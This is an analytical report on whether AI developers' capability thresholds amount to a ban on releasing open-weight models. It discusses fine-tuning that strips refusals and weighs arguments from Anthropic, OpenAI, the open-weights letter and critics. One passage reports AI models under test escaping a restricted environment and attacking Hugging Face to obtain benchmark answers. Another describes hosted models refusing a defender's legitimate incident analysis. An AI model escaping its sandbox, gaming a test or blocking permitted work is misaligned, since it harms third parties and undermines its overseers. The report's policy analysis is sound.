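# Whether AI developers' capability thresholds would rule out open-weight model release

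## What open weights and capability thresholds are, and where they conflict

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer's published policy requires stated safeguards before it releases the model. Several of the largest AI developers have adopted such thresholds since 2023. Advocates of open release object that a downloadable model can never meet these requirements, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards, so the thresholds effectively ban open models near the frontier. Defenders of the thresholds reply that making a model free to download does not make its capabilities less dangerous.

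### Weights and fine-tuning

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. To set them, the developer trains the model on a vast quantity of text, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished file can use the model without paying for that training, and needs only enough computing power to run it.

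The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, code and data. Most models that people call "open source" fall in between, because their developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. Withholding the data and code matters less for risk than one might expect because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model.

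The usual way to repurpose a model is fine-tuning, which continues training from the finished weights on a much smaller set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes, or a university might adapt it to a language that the original developer neglected. The same procedure works for harmful purposes. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, further training on examples of compliance can undo that. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning, but on their own servers, where they can see the customer's training data. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, required any automated fine-tuning service to filter the customer's data for harmful material and then check that the model's harmlessness training had not weakened. Nobody is in a position to do either when a user fine-tunes downloaded weights.

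### Which safeguards outlast a download

A closed developer has a fairly long list of safeguards, most of which depend on the developer standing between the model and the user.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Still in the file, though further training can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
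| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see private use |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off abusive customers | There is no account to close |
| Usage policy | The developer enforces it by restricting access | It survives as licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer changes or retires the model for everyone | Old copies keep working |

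The right-hand column depends mostly on refusals, which can be easy to get past. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this in 2026 while measuring hacking skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without retraining the model. This is one model in one domain, and a developer who tried harder might do better.

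*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that once weights are released, safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply. The framework is the joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes large open-weight models, so the claim cannot be attributed to hostility towards openness. It is slightly too strong, however, because removing hazardous text from training data also remains effective after release, and the framework elsewhere describes this as one of the most durable defences available. But a model that never learned something dangerous is better described as less capable than as dangerous with safeguards, which will matter for where it falls relative to a threshold.

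Closed models can be misused too. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have used hosted fine-tuning services to override a closed model's refusals. But the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and respond, while an attacker who has the weights can work in private for as long as it takes.

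A developer cannot reverse an open-weight release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere. A company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, which is an argument for waiting in doubtful cases. But waiting can also do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

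### Safety frameworks and the threshold rule

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 was the first. It was based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic sorted AI models into "AI Safety Levels" by what they could do, and attached two sets of duties to each level: deployment measures for harm from people using the model, and containment measures for harm that could follow from someone merely possessing it, for instance after stealing the weights. If the company's models became more capable faster than it could put the measures in place, it would pause training or hold back the release.

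OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would score each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards, which it called mitigations. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigations. A model that scored high or critical before mitigations could therefore still be deployed if the safeguards lowered its score enough. In a February 2025 progress report, OpenAI gave refusals, data redaction, usage policies, usage monitoring, enforcement and alerting partners as examples of safeguards, most of which a company carries out while running a service.

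On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Meta and Mistral AI, both known for open releases, and Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after mitigation stayed below them. If no mitigation could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model. METR, a research organisation that had proposed such policies in 2023, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a deployment.

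The details differ a good deal, but most threshold rules share a form:

*If a model's capability in a dangerous domain reaches level T, release it only with safeguards that bring the residual risk below R.*

T concerns what the model can do, and R concerns how much risk the developer will accept once the safeguards are in place. Developers often state R in words rather than as a number. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI's second framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves the company to judge how much is sufficient.

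### Where the rule and open release collide

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. Testers find that, with its refusals switched off, Heron can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen. The company chose this ability as its capability threshold, T. It is considering two ways of releasing the model.

If the company offers Heron through an API, the refusals work alongside filters that catch questions about pathogens, and staff can review suspicious accounts and close them. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the refusals still has to get past the filters, and repeated attempts may draw attention. When someone succeeds, the company can fix the weakness for every user at once. These measures may or may not bring the risk below R, but the company can adjust many things before it gives up on offering Heron this way.

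If the developer publishes Heron's weights, the attacker runs the model without the filters and trains the refusals away. This takes some skill and, for the largest models, a lot of computing power, so at first only a few people may manage it. But a few may be enough. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download.

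A little notation shows what the argument needs. Write *r(M, S)* for the risk from model *M* when safeguards *S* are at work. Let *W* be the safeguards inside the weights and *D* the ones the developer operates. The API release passes if

*r(M, W + D) < R.*

In the open release *D* drops out, because no one can make a downloader use it. The attacker can also swap *M* for a retrained version *M\**, which has only the safeguards *W\** that survived the retraining. So the open release passes only if

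*r(M\*, W\*) < R* for every *M\** that an attacker could feasibly make.

An attacker can choose to leave Heron unchanged, so the open test is at least as hard to pass as the closed one, assuming that *D* does not itself add risk. Under the Seoul wording, T is the point at which the risk would be intolerable without mitigation, so Heron with no safeguards exceeds R. The open release therefore fails if retraining can remove *W* entirely and leave Heron's abilities intact. Above T, an open release passes only if the safeguards inside the weights are sufficient by themselves against someone who retrains the model.

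That derivation rests on definitions and simple mechanics, except for the claim that retraining can strip the safeguards, which depends on the state of the technology. On the evidence of 2025, the claim was fair. According to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the protective fine-tuning methods of the time could be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. Researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, which would withstand such retraining. If they succeed, the derivation will no longer hold, even if the rule stays the same.

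Open weights also reach defenders, who can run and adapt them on their own systems. This offers a second way to resolve the conflict, which the notation leaves out because it treats the rest of the world as fixed. Tse and colleagues allow that open weights could lower the overall risk if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the same models. This is possible, but a developer would need some evidence of it before relying on it for Heron, since attackers get the file on the same day as defenders.

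Suppose instead the tests had shown that no version of Heron could give the biology graduate that kind of help. The rule would then require no filters, monitoring or account bans for this capability, so releasing the weights would remove no required safeguard, and the company could publish them. The tests have to cover the most that an outsider could get out of the weights, because fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for this by placing a model at the third safety level if it had the dangerous capability either at once or after further training and similar improvements costing less than 1% as much as the original training. OpenAI has since tested an open model by fine-tuning it for harm itself. Tse and colleagues would go further and set the threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, so the threshold would conflict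 with open release for more models.

Open models may not stay below a given capability threshold for long. AISI estimated in 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made that April.

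Requirements to secure model weights are a separate obstacle to open release. Anthropic's third level required the company to protect its weights well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Publishing the same weights would seem to defeat the purpose. METR found commitments on weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks. The Seoul text, however, refers to securing "unreleased model weights", so a company could apparently end the duty by releasing them. Whether a given framework allows this depends on its wording.

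### Four possible answers

The claim that a threshold would stop the company from publishing Heron can mean several things, which people on both sides of the dispute tend not to distinguish.

The threshold is a *formal bar* if the framework's wording forbids publishing the weights of any model above T. Better safeguards would then make no difference, and the company would have to amend its policy before releasing Heron. The Seoul commitments contain no such bar, since their test is the risk that remains after safeguards and they do not mention open release.

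It is a *practical bar* if the framework permits the release only on conditions that no open-weight model can currently meet. The derivation above supports this charge. The company could truthfully deny having banned open models, but it still could not release Heron's weights under the framework.

It is a *delay* if the release has to wait for something identifiable, such as the outcome of a trial period or better defences in the wider world. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI used a trial period for its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for waiting on better defences, since it provided that a model might drop to a lower safety level if, say,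 biological or cyber defences improved. A practical bar can turn into a delay once somebody finds a way to meet its conditions, but calling it a delay is merely optimistic until there is some reason to expect that.

Finally, there is *no bar* if Heron falls below T, if the company's framework sets no threshold for the danger in question, or if the company concludes that releasing the weights would still leave the risk below R. The company may still keep the weights private for a reason unrelated to the threshold, such as preferring to sell access.

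## The case that thresholds amount to a ban on open models

When advocates of open models call capability thresholds a ban, they usually mean that the thresholds rule out open release in practice, because only a company running its model as a service could meet the conditions. They seldom mean that a framework forbids publication outright. They also make arguments about who profits from the thresholds, how little anyone knows about the risks, what goes wrong inside closed laboratories, and what customers and defenders lose when the best models stay private.

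Most of these writers had governments in mind, so not all of their arguments apply to thresholds that companies adopt voluntarily. A legal threshold binds every developer within the law's reach, while a company's own threshold leaves its competitors free to publish. An objection to state coercion may therefore be a good argument against the law but irrelevant to the company policy. An objection that the tests measure the wrong thing applies to both.

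### The letter of July 2026

The arguments reached a wide audience in the summer of 2026, when the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, set off an industry campaign to defend open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The Trump administration was considering restrictions at the time. The reported options included trade block-lists, security warnings and perhaps an executive order aimed at open models (Open Source Initiative, *Openness Made All of This Possible*).

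The campaign's main text is NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. PPC Land gave the number as 77 when it reported Anthropic's reply of 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270. Anthropic never signed, and OpenAI and Google joined late. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become the focus of coverage.

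The signatories first argue on economic grounds that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and let customers keep their data and switch suppliers. They say competition then spreads from models to chips, cloud services and applications. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but contend that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

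The signatories ask policymakers for wider access to computing power, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask lawmakers not to confuse theft with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. In the letter, they oppose government restrictions but do not object to company thresholds as such, and Meta and OpenAI both signed it while keeping their own frameworks.

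The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that phrase would rule out capability thresholds of any kind, because a threshold applies before anyone has come to harm, based on what a model could do. But more than 270 organisations agreed to the wording, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks about its own release policy.

### Conditions that suit a hosted service

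Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the software developer Xe Iaso (2026) responded that such testing is "functionally a ban". Iaso argues that people run open models to keep private data on hardware they control and to decide for themselves which requests are acceptable. If officials had to review models before release, Iaso contends, progress would stay inside a few large laboratories.

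That argument is incomplete, because a test is a ban only if open models cannot pass it, and Iaso does not explain why they could not. The model that Iaso runs locally, mostly to operate software tools and summarise chat messages, might never face the test, because the industry proposals that Anthropic welcomed would exempt less capable models.

A supporter of compulsory reviews, writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that reviews are ineffective unless dangerous models that fail them are banned, and that somebody must therefore find a way to restrict access to dangerous open-weight models. Enforcing reviews this way would ban any model that failed, but whether that amounts to a ban on open models depends on the pass mark.

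The AI Frontiers guest article *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives reasons to expect a safety standard that disfavours open models. Legislators and courts disagree about what counts as acceptable risk or reasonable care, and the customs they can consult come mainly from closed developers. Closed developers can also comply more easily with export controls or licensing rules, because they control who uses their models and keep custody of the weights, which open developers release. Several American states have exempted cheap or small models from their rules or proposals, but these exemptions end near the frontier, at what the article calls a "regulatory cliff".

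The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models lapses once a model crosses the Act's high-impact capability threshold, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. The developer then takes on more duties but can still publish the model if it is able to perform them. A proposal that the AI Frontiers writer attributes to members of the US Congress goes further. It would license only low-risk frontier models for open release, which would formally bar open release of any frontier model above that risk level.

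The complaint is strongest against rules that prescribe particular measures. If a rule requires account monitoring and the power to withdraw the model, publishing Heron, the imaginary model that can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, breaks it by definition, however well the developer has protected the weights. Most company frameworks require only that the residual risk stay below R, which an open release could in principle satisfy. But a company still has to decide what evidence it would accept, and one that has only worked with filters and monitoring may not know how to credit anything else.

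The AI Frontiers writer also criticises decisions that no law required. OpenAI approved gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, partly because it was less capable than the best closed models. Meta, long a champion of open release, had begun to cite "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. The writer sees the two companies converging on a practice of keeping the leading models closed and releasing only weaker ones. This version of the argument does apply to voluntary thresholds, because if the few companies able to train the most capable models all follow this practice, those models can stay closed without any law requiring it.

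The writer's remedy is to spread responsibility for mitigation more widely. Developers can remove hazardous material from training data, and businesses that build products on a model can filter prompts. Banks can block transactions, security firms can repair software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. A framework that credits only the developer's safeguards would overstate the risk of an open release. This correction is fair, but its effect may be modest. Suppliers of laboratory materials were presumably already screening customers when the company decided that Heron's abilities called for further safeguards. If the company took that screening into account when it set T, it cannot count the screening again as a reason to publish.

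The same writer accepts more oversight than Iaso does. If necessary, the writer says, governments could require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with official testing institutes, and document a considered decision, but developers would still decide whether to release the model. The writer rejects a rule that would treat uncertainty about a frontier model as a reason not to publish it.

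### Who profits from the thresholds

Companies that sell access to closed models wrote several of the leading frameworks, and open models undercut their prices. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which firms bend public rules to their advantage. On this view, safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

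A company that already runs filters and monitors accounts pays little extra when the law requires both, but a competitor that offers only a downloadable file has to change its product. Customers who relied on the file then buy access from the incumbents. The Open Source Initiative expects this would leave start-ups with fewer and more expensive options. The Next Web quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic did not sign the July letter because open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy".

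Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this motive in the reply of 27 July. He opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that this would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise reads Anthropic's proposals as narrower than a ban. But a company that opposes such a direct form of protection can still benefit from a less direct one. Masnick complains that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while seeking to restrict what makes open models good. He is referring particularly to distillation, which is a dispute about how developers train models rather than about thresholds.

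A rule can be sensible even if the companies that support it profit from it, and many of the letter's signatories have interests of their own. NVIDIA sells the chips on which people run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and Hugging Face hosts the files. The closed laboratories also don't always want the same law. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, with civil penalties for non-compliance, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version.

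Self-interest matters more when a rule leaves a lot to judgement. If a framework requires only "sufficient" safeguards, a company that earns its money from closed access has a financial incentive to judge an open release's safeguards insufficient, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it decided for safety or commercial reasons.

Sacks's charge, though, concerns public regulation. Anthropic's own threshold places no burden on Mistral, and Anthropic needs no safety reason to keep its weights private. An advocate who wants to extend the charge to voluntary frameworks needs the AI Frontiers writer's point about custom. If a court judges an open developer by what careful companies normally do, and the companies it looks to are closed, one firm's voluntary policy can become the standard of care for everyone. Voluntary thresholds could plausibly become mandatory this way, but the argument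 then depends on legislators or courts actually making them so.

### How much evidence a decision needs

The AI Frontiers writer also argues that the science is too unsettled to justify keeping models closed. On this view, policymakers should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, and how confident anyone is in those estimates. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the writer cites, found wide disagreement among experts about the chance of losing control of advanced AI. It also found it unclear how AI affects the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, and what practical effect it has on people trying to make pandemic pathogens. The writer concludes that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that the state should restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

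Some of that evidence is now out of date. In August 2025 the writer could say that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models escaped a restricted test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a piece of commercial software, then attacked the company from 9 to 13 July. They were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and reached accounts on four public services. The episode makes it hard to call the hacking ability of frontier models speculative, although it is not evidence about biology.

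Even where the evidence is thin, it does not follow that a developer should publish. A release is irreversible, so the developer has to compare publishing now with waiting for better tests. Let *p* be the chance that the weights would enable a catastrophe, *H* the cost of that catastrophe, *b* the monthly benefit of having the model open if it is safe, and *n* the number of months before the tests give an answer. If waiting would reveal the danger in time, publishing at once is better only when

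*(1 − p) × b × n > p × H.*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that openness is worth 1 unit a month, the wait lasts six months, and a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Publishing immediately makes sense only if *p*, the probability that doing so causes the catastrophe, is below about 0.06%. When nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten, calling the danger unproven does little to show that *p* is that low.

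The formula also supports advocates' fear of indefinite delay. If the tests remain inconclusive, *n* keeps growing, and so do the losses from waiting, which may include medical research that never happens. A developer that delays release should therefore state what evidence would change its decision.

If tests cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, a company's threshold is as unreliable as a regulator's. But the argument's demand for strong evidence before restricting people applies only to law, because it concerns coercion. The AI Frontiers writer compares restrictions on open models with restrictions on speech, groceries and electricity, which governments may not impose on a hunch. A company that withholds its own model on a hunch is not coercing anyone, because nobody had a right to the model.

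### Accidents and leaks inside closed laboratories

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, considers AI potentially catastrophic but ranks open models as the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory while staff are testing a new model. A closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, so one malicious employee with access could leak it. Open models, by contrast, come out after testing and after comparable models have been available as paid services for some time.

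The Hugging Face breach fits the first half of this argument well. The attackers were models under test at OpenAI, including a prototype that the company never meant to release, and keeping their weights private did not protect Hugging Face. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, November 2026) makes a similar argument. The writer, who discloses working for a company that serves open models, sees the main danger in the frontier laboratories' internal systems, which might help build ever more capable successors. In the writer's view, current open models are not capable enough to do that, and other laboratories lack the computing power to use them for it.

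The point about leaks gives the advocates' case only limited help. Sanfilippo says a leak is dangerous because it puts the world "back in the situation of open models". But if it would be a disaster for strangers to get a dangerous model's weights through theft, it would also be one if the developer released them. He would have to answer that open releases come later and with weaker models, when the world has had time to adjust. His argument therefore defends open models that trail the frontier, but gives no reason to publish a frontier model whose abilities are above T. It also weakens as the lag shortens, which Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says is happening.

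Sanfilippo does expose a gap in any framework that treats release as the only dangerous moment. A company could withhold Heron's weights for good reasons and still test Heron carelessly, or store it where a single disgruntled engineer could copy it. The remedy would be to add rules for internal use and weight security while keeping the rule on publication as strict as it is.

His other complaint is that voluntary thresholds let a single company judge alone whether a model is safe enough. He says a few chief executives are making choices for humanity that nobody selected them to make. He proposes a joint safety organisation with experts from around the world and recognition from the governments concerned. danielms also wants outside regulation, arguing that companies will not regulate themselves. Iaso would surely dislike both proposals. The advocates agree that thresholds can treat open models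 unfairly, but some would replace company judgement with binding common rules, and others call such rules a ban.

### Dependence on a few providers

If every model near the frontier stays closed, everyone who needs one must rent it. The AI Frontiers writer calls this "digital feudalism". Workers and public agencies would depend on a handful of companies for tools they could not inspect or adapt. The writer cites over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen as evidence that people adapt models when they have the weights. The Open Source Initiative adds that the holder of an open model can keep using one version indefinitely and run it without an internet connection. Customers of a closed model can lose access to it, as Masnick recounts happened in 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for a while under pressure from the US government.

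This objection applies to both voluntary and mandatory thresholds, and it rests on a real omission. The threshold rule limits the risk of releasing a model but does not account for the harm of withholding it. One company's refusal to release a model may do little harm, but if every leading developer applies the same rule, the result is a concentration of power that no framework requires anyone to consider.

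The omission is more serious if many people need the abilities that thresholds restrict. A hospital that wants a model to draft its notes privately does not need Heron's knowledge of pathogens. The July signatories themselves recommend reserving frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. If users followed that advice, open models below the thresholds would meet most of the demand. The difficulty arises when a useful ability is also dangerous, as in computer security, where finding a flaw is the first step to both repairing and exploiting it.

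### Whether openness favours defenders

Advocates' best example is Hugging Face's account of its own breach. The company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified OpenAI's models as the attackers. The disclosure describes how the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials from one processing machine, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with the public models on its site.

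The defenders needed to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, submitting real attack commands and malicious code for analysis. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Forlini later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which, according to Hugging Face, refused a large part of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

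Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test a capable local model before they need one. Security trainers at the SANS Institute agreed that a local model is sometimes the better tool. But Hugging Face added that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. This was also a single incident, and the attacker happened to be a closed model. It shows that open weights can help a defender, but not how often they would help an intruder just as much.

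Providers could also address the problem without releasing weights, by lifting their safeguards for defenders whose identity they have checked. The Next Web describes an Anthropic programme of this sort, Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cyber models while the weights stay private. Vetting would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had enrolled before the attack, and it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to a supplier. Sanfilippo also objects that such programmes leave people out. He says the volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find all the bugs they otherwise could, while attackers can take an open model and train it further for hacking. His example also counts against open release, since the attackers he describes are using open weights.

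The Open Source Initiative makes the stronger claim that research it had cited found no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. Few of its allies go that far. The AI Frontiers writer grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one, and that is hard to deny given how fine-tuning works. The better argument is that openness helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

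Amodei disputes this. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour the attacker, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines showed. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to its customers over the internet, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Much of that time doesn't depend on how good the defender's AI model is, so giving both sides the same weights would not make them equal.

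This answers the general claim that openness favours defenders, but it is a poor answer to Hugging Face's experience. It suggests that a threshold for biology may need to be stricter about open release than one for hacking. Amodei would leave such questions to rigorous testing before release, but testing a model can only partly answer them. Tests can show how much the model helps a would-be attacker, but not how long a country needs to make and distribute a vaccine. That depends on the country's factories and health services, so a developer deciding whether to publish would have to find it out elsewhere.

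## The case for applying the same thresholds to open and closed models

Companies that sell closed models mostly deny that they want open ones banned. They say models should be judged by what they can do, so one standard should cover both kinds. Some writers outside the companies broadly agree but would give open developers more room. A common standard can still stop far more open releases than closed ones. The two sides disagree over whether that reflects a real difference in risk or the interests of the companies proposing the standard.

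### Amodei's position

In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Amodei begins with two fears. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America has and use it for military supremacy or repression. He argues that open weights hardly matter here, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have seriously flawed aims. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this case, because developers lose control of them.

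Amodei supports controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing. Only testing bears directly on whether to release a model. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. In his view, whether open models are more dangerous and whether anyone can reduce the danger should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentions research on modular training as one promising way to make open weights safer.

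This is not a formal bar, but Amodei does not specify exactly what the testers would test. If they tested Heron with its refusals working, it might pass whether open or hosted, and the test would miss what someone who downloaded it could do with it. If they first trained the refusals away, as an attacker would, the open version would fail, while the hosted version could still pass because of its filters and monitoring. The second test is more sensible, and open models near the frontier are more likely to fail it.

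Amodei's praise for open models is also conditional, since he calls them a public good only if they lack dangerous capabilities. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the statement ambiguous. He says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic did not address what should happen then. If that forecast is right, Amodei's praise will soon no longer apply to the best open models.

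Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and would need to include even the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Until testing is global, a mandatory American test would hold back American open developers while people could still download Chinese weights.

### Anthropic's proposed law

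Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in June called the Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit.

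A start-up or university would therefore be exempt even if it trained a very large model. That partly answers the complaint that only rich companies could afford to comply. But a small company that built a Heron cheaply would also be exempt, so the proposal does not quite match Amodei's later call to test all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic recognises that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capabilities. Amodei complains that distillation lets developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, which makes the issue more pressing.

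Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would publish the results, report on their overall risk every six months, and have an independent evaluator publish a review.

Accounts differ on how much power the government would then have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block a deployment, with Anthropic's from the same month, in which the government could block or reverse one. Anthropic's document is more tentative than either description, since it offers a range of options and says lawmakers could start with a lighter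 touch.

Under the main option, an agency could act if an evaluation found that a company's deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. It could fine the company, bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases make it restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court, limiting it to a list of violations, and holding equally capable models to the same standards.

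The part of the document on developers' duties does not mention open weights, and several of its provisions suit them badly. A company can obey an order to restrict its model only if it hosts the model and has not published the weights. A ban on further releases could therefore last indefinitely, because the publisher of Heron's weights could not correct the violation. Developers would also have 15 days to report any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights. If an open model's licence forbids removing its refusals, its developer might have to file a report every time it learned that someone had removed them.

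Anthropic justifies its security rules by saying that a model safe enough to deploy is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". It is hard to see how a developer could accept this reasoning and still publish the weights of a model the law covered.

Yet the same proposal might do little to stop a dangerous open release. Developers would publish their main documents when they deployed a model or every six months, so the agency might learn of a danger only after thousands of people had downloaded the weights. The remedies Anthropic lists do not include an order stopping a developer with a clean record from releasing its next model. The proposal seems to have been written with hosted models in mind. Fear of the penalties could still deter a large developer from an open release, but the proposal would not restrict developers small enough to be exempt.

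### OpenAI's statements from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's public position has changed more than Anthropic's. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, and published the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2024) later told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that it did so because selling access would help pay for its research and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. Safety and revenue both favoured keeping GPT-3 closed, so it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more.

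OpenAI argued most clearly for equal treatment in its 2024 comment. It proposed that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build a model should assess it for catastrophic risks and reduce any high risk before releasing it, whether through an API or as weights. Cheaper models would be exempt because the tests could consume a large share of a small developer's budget.

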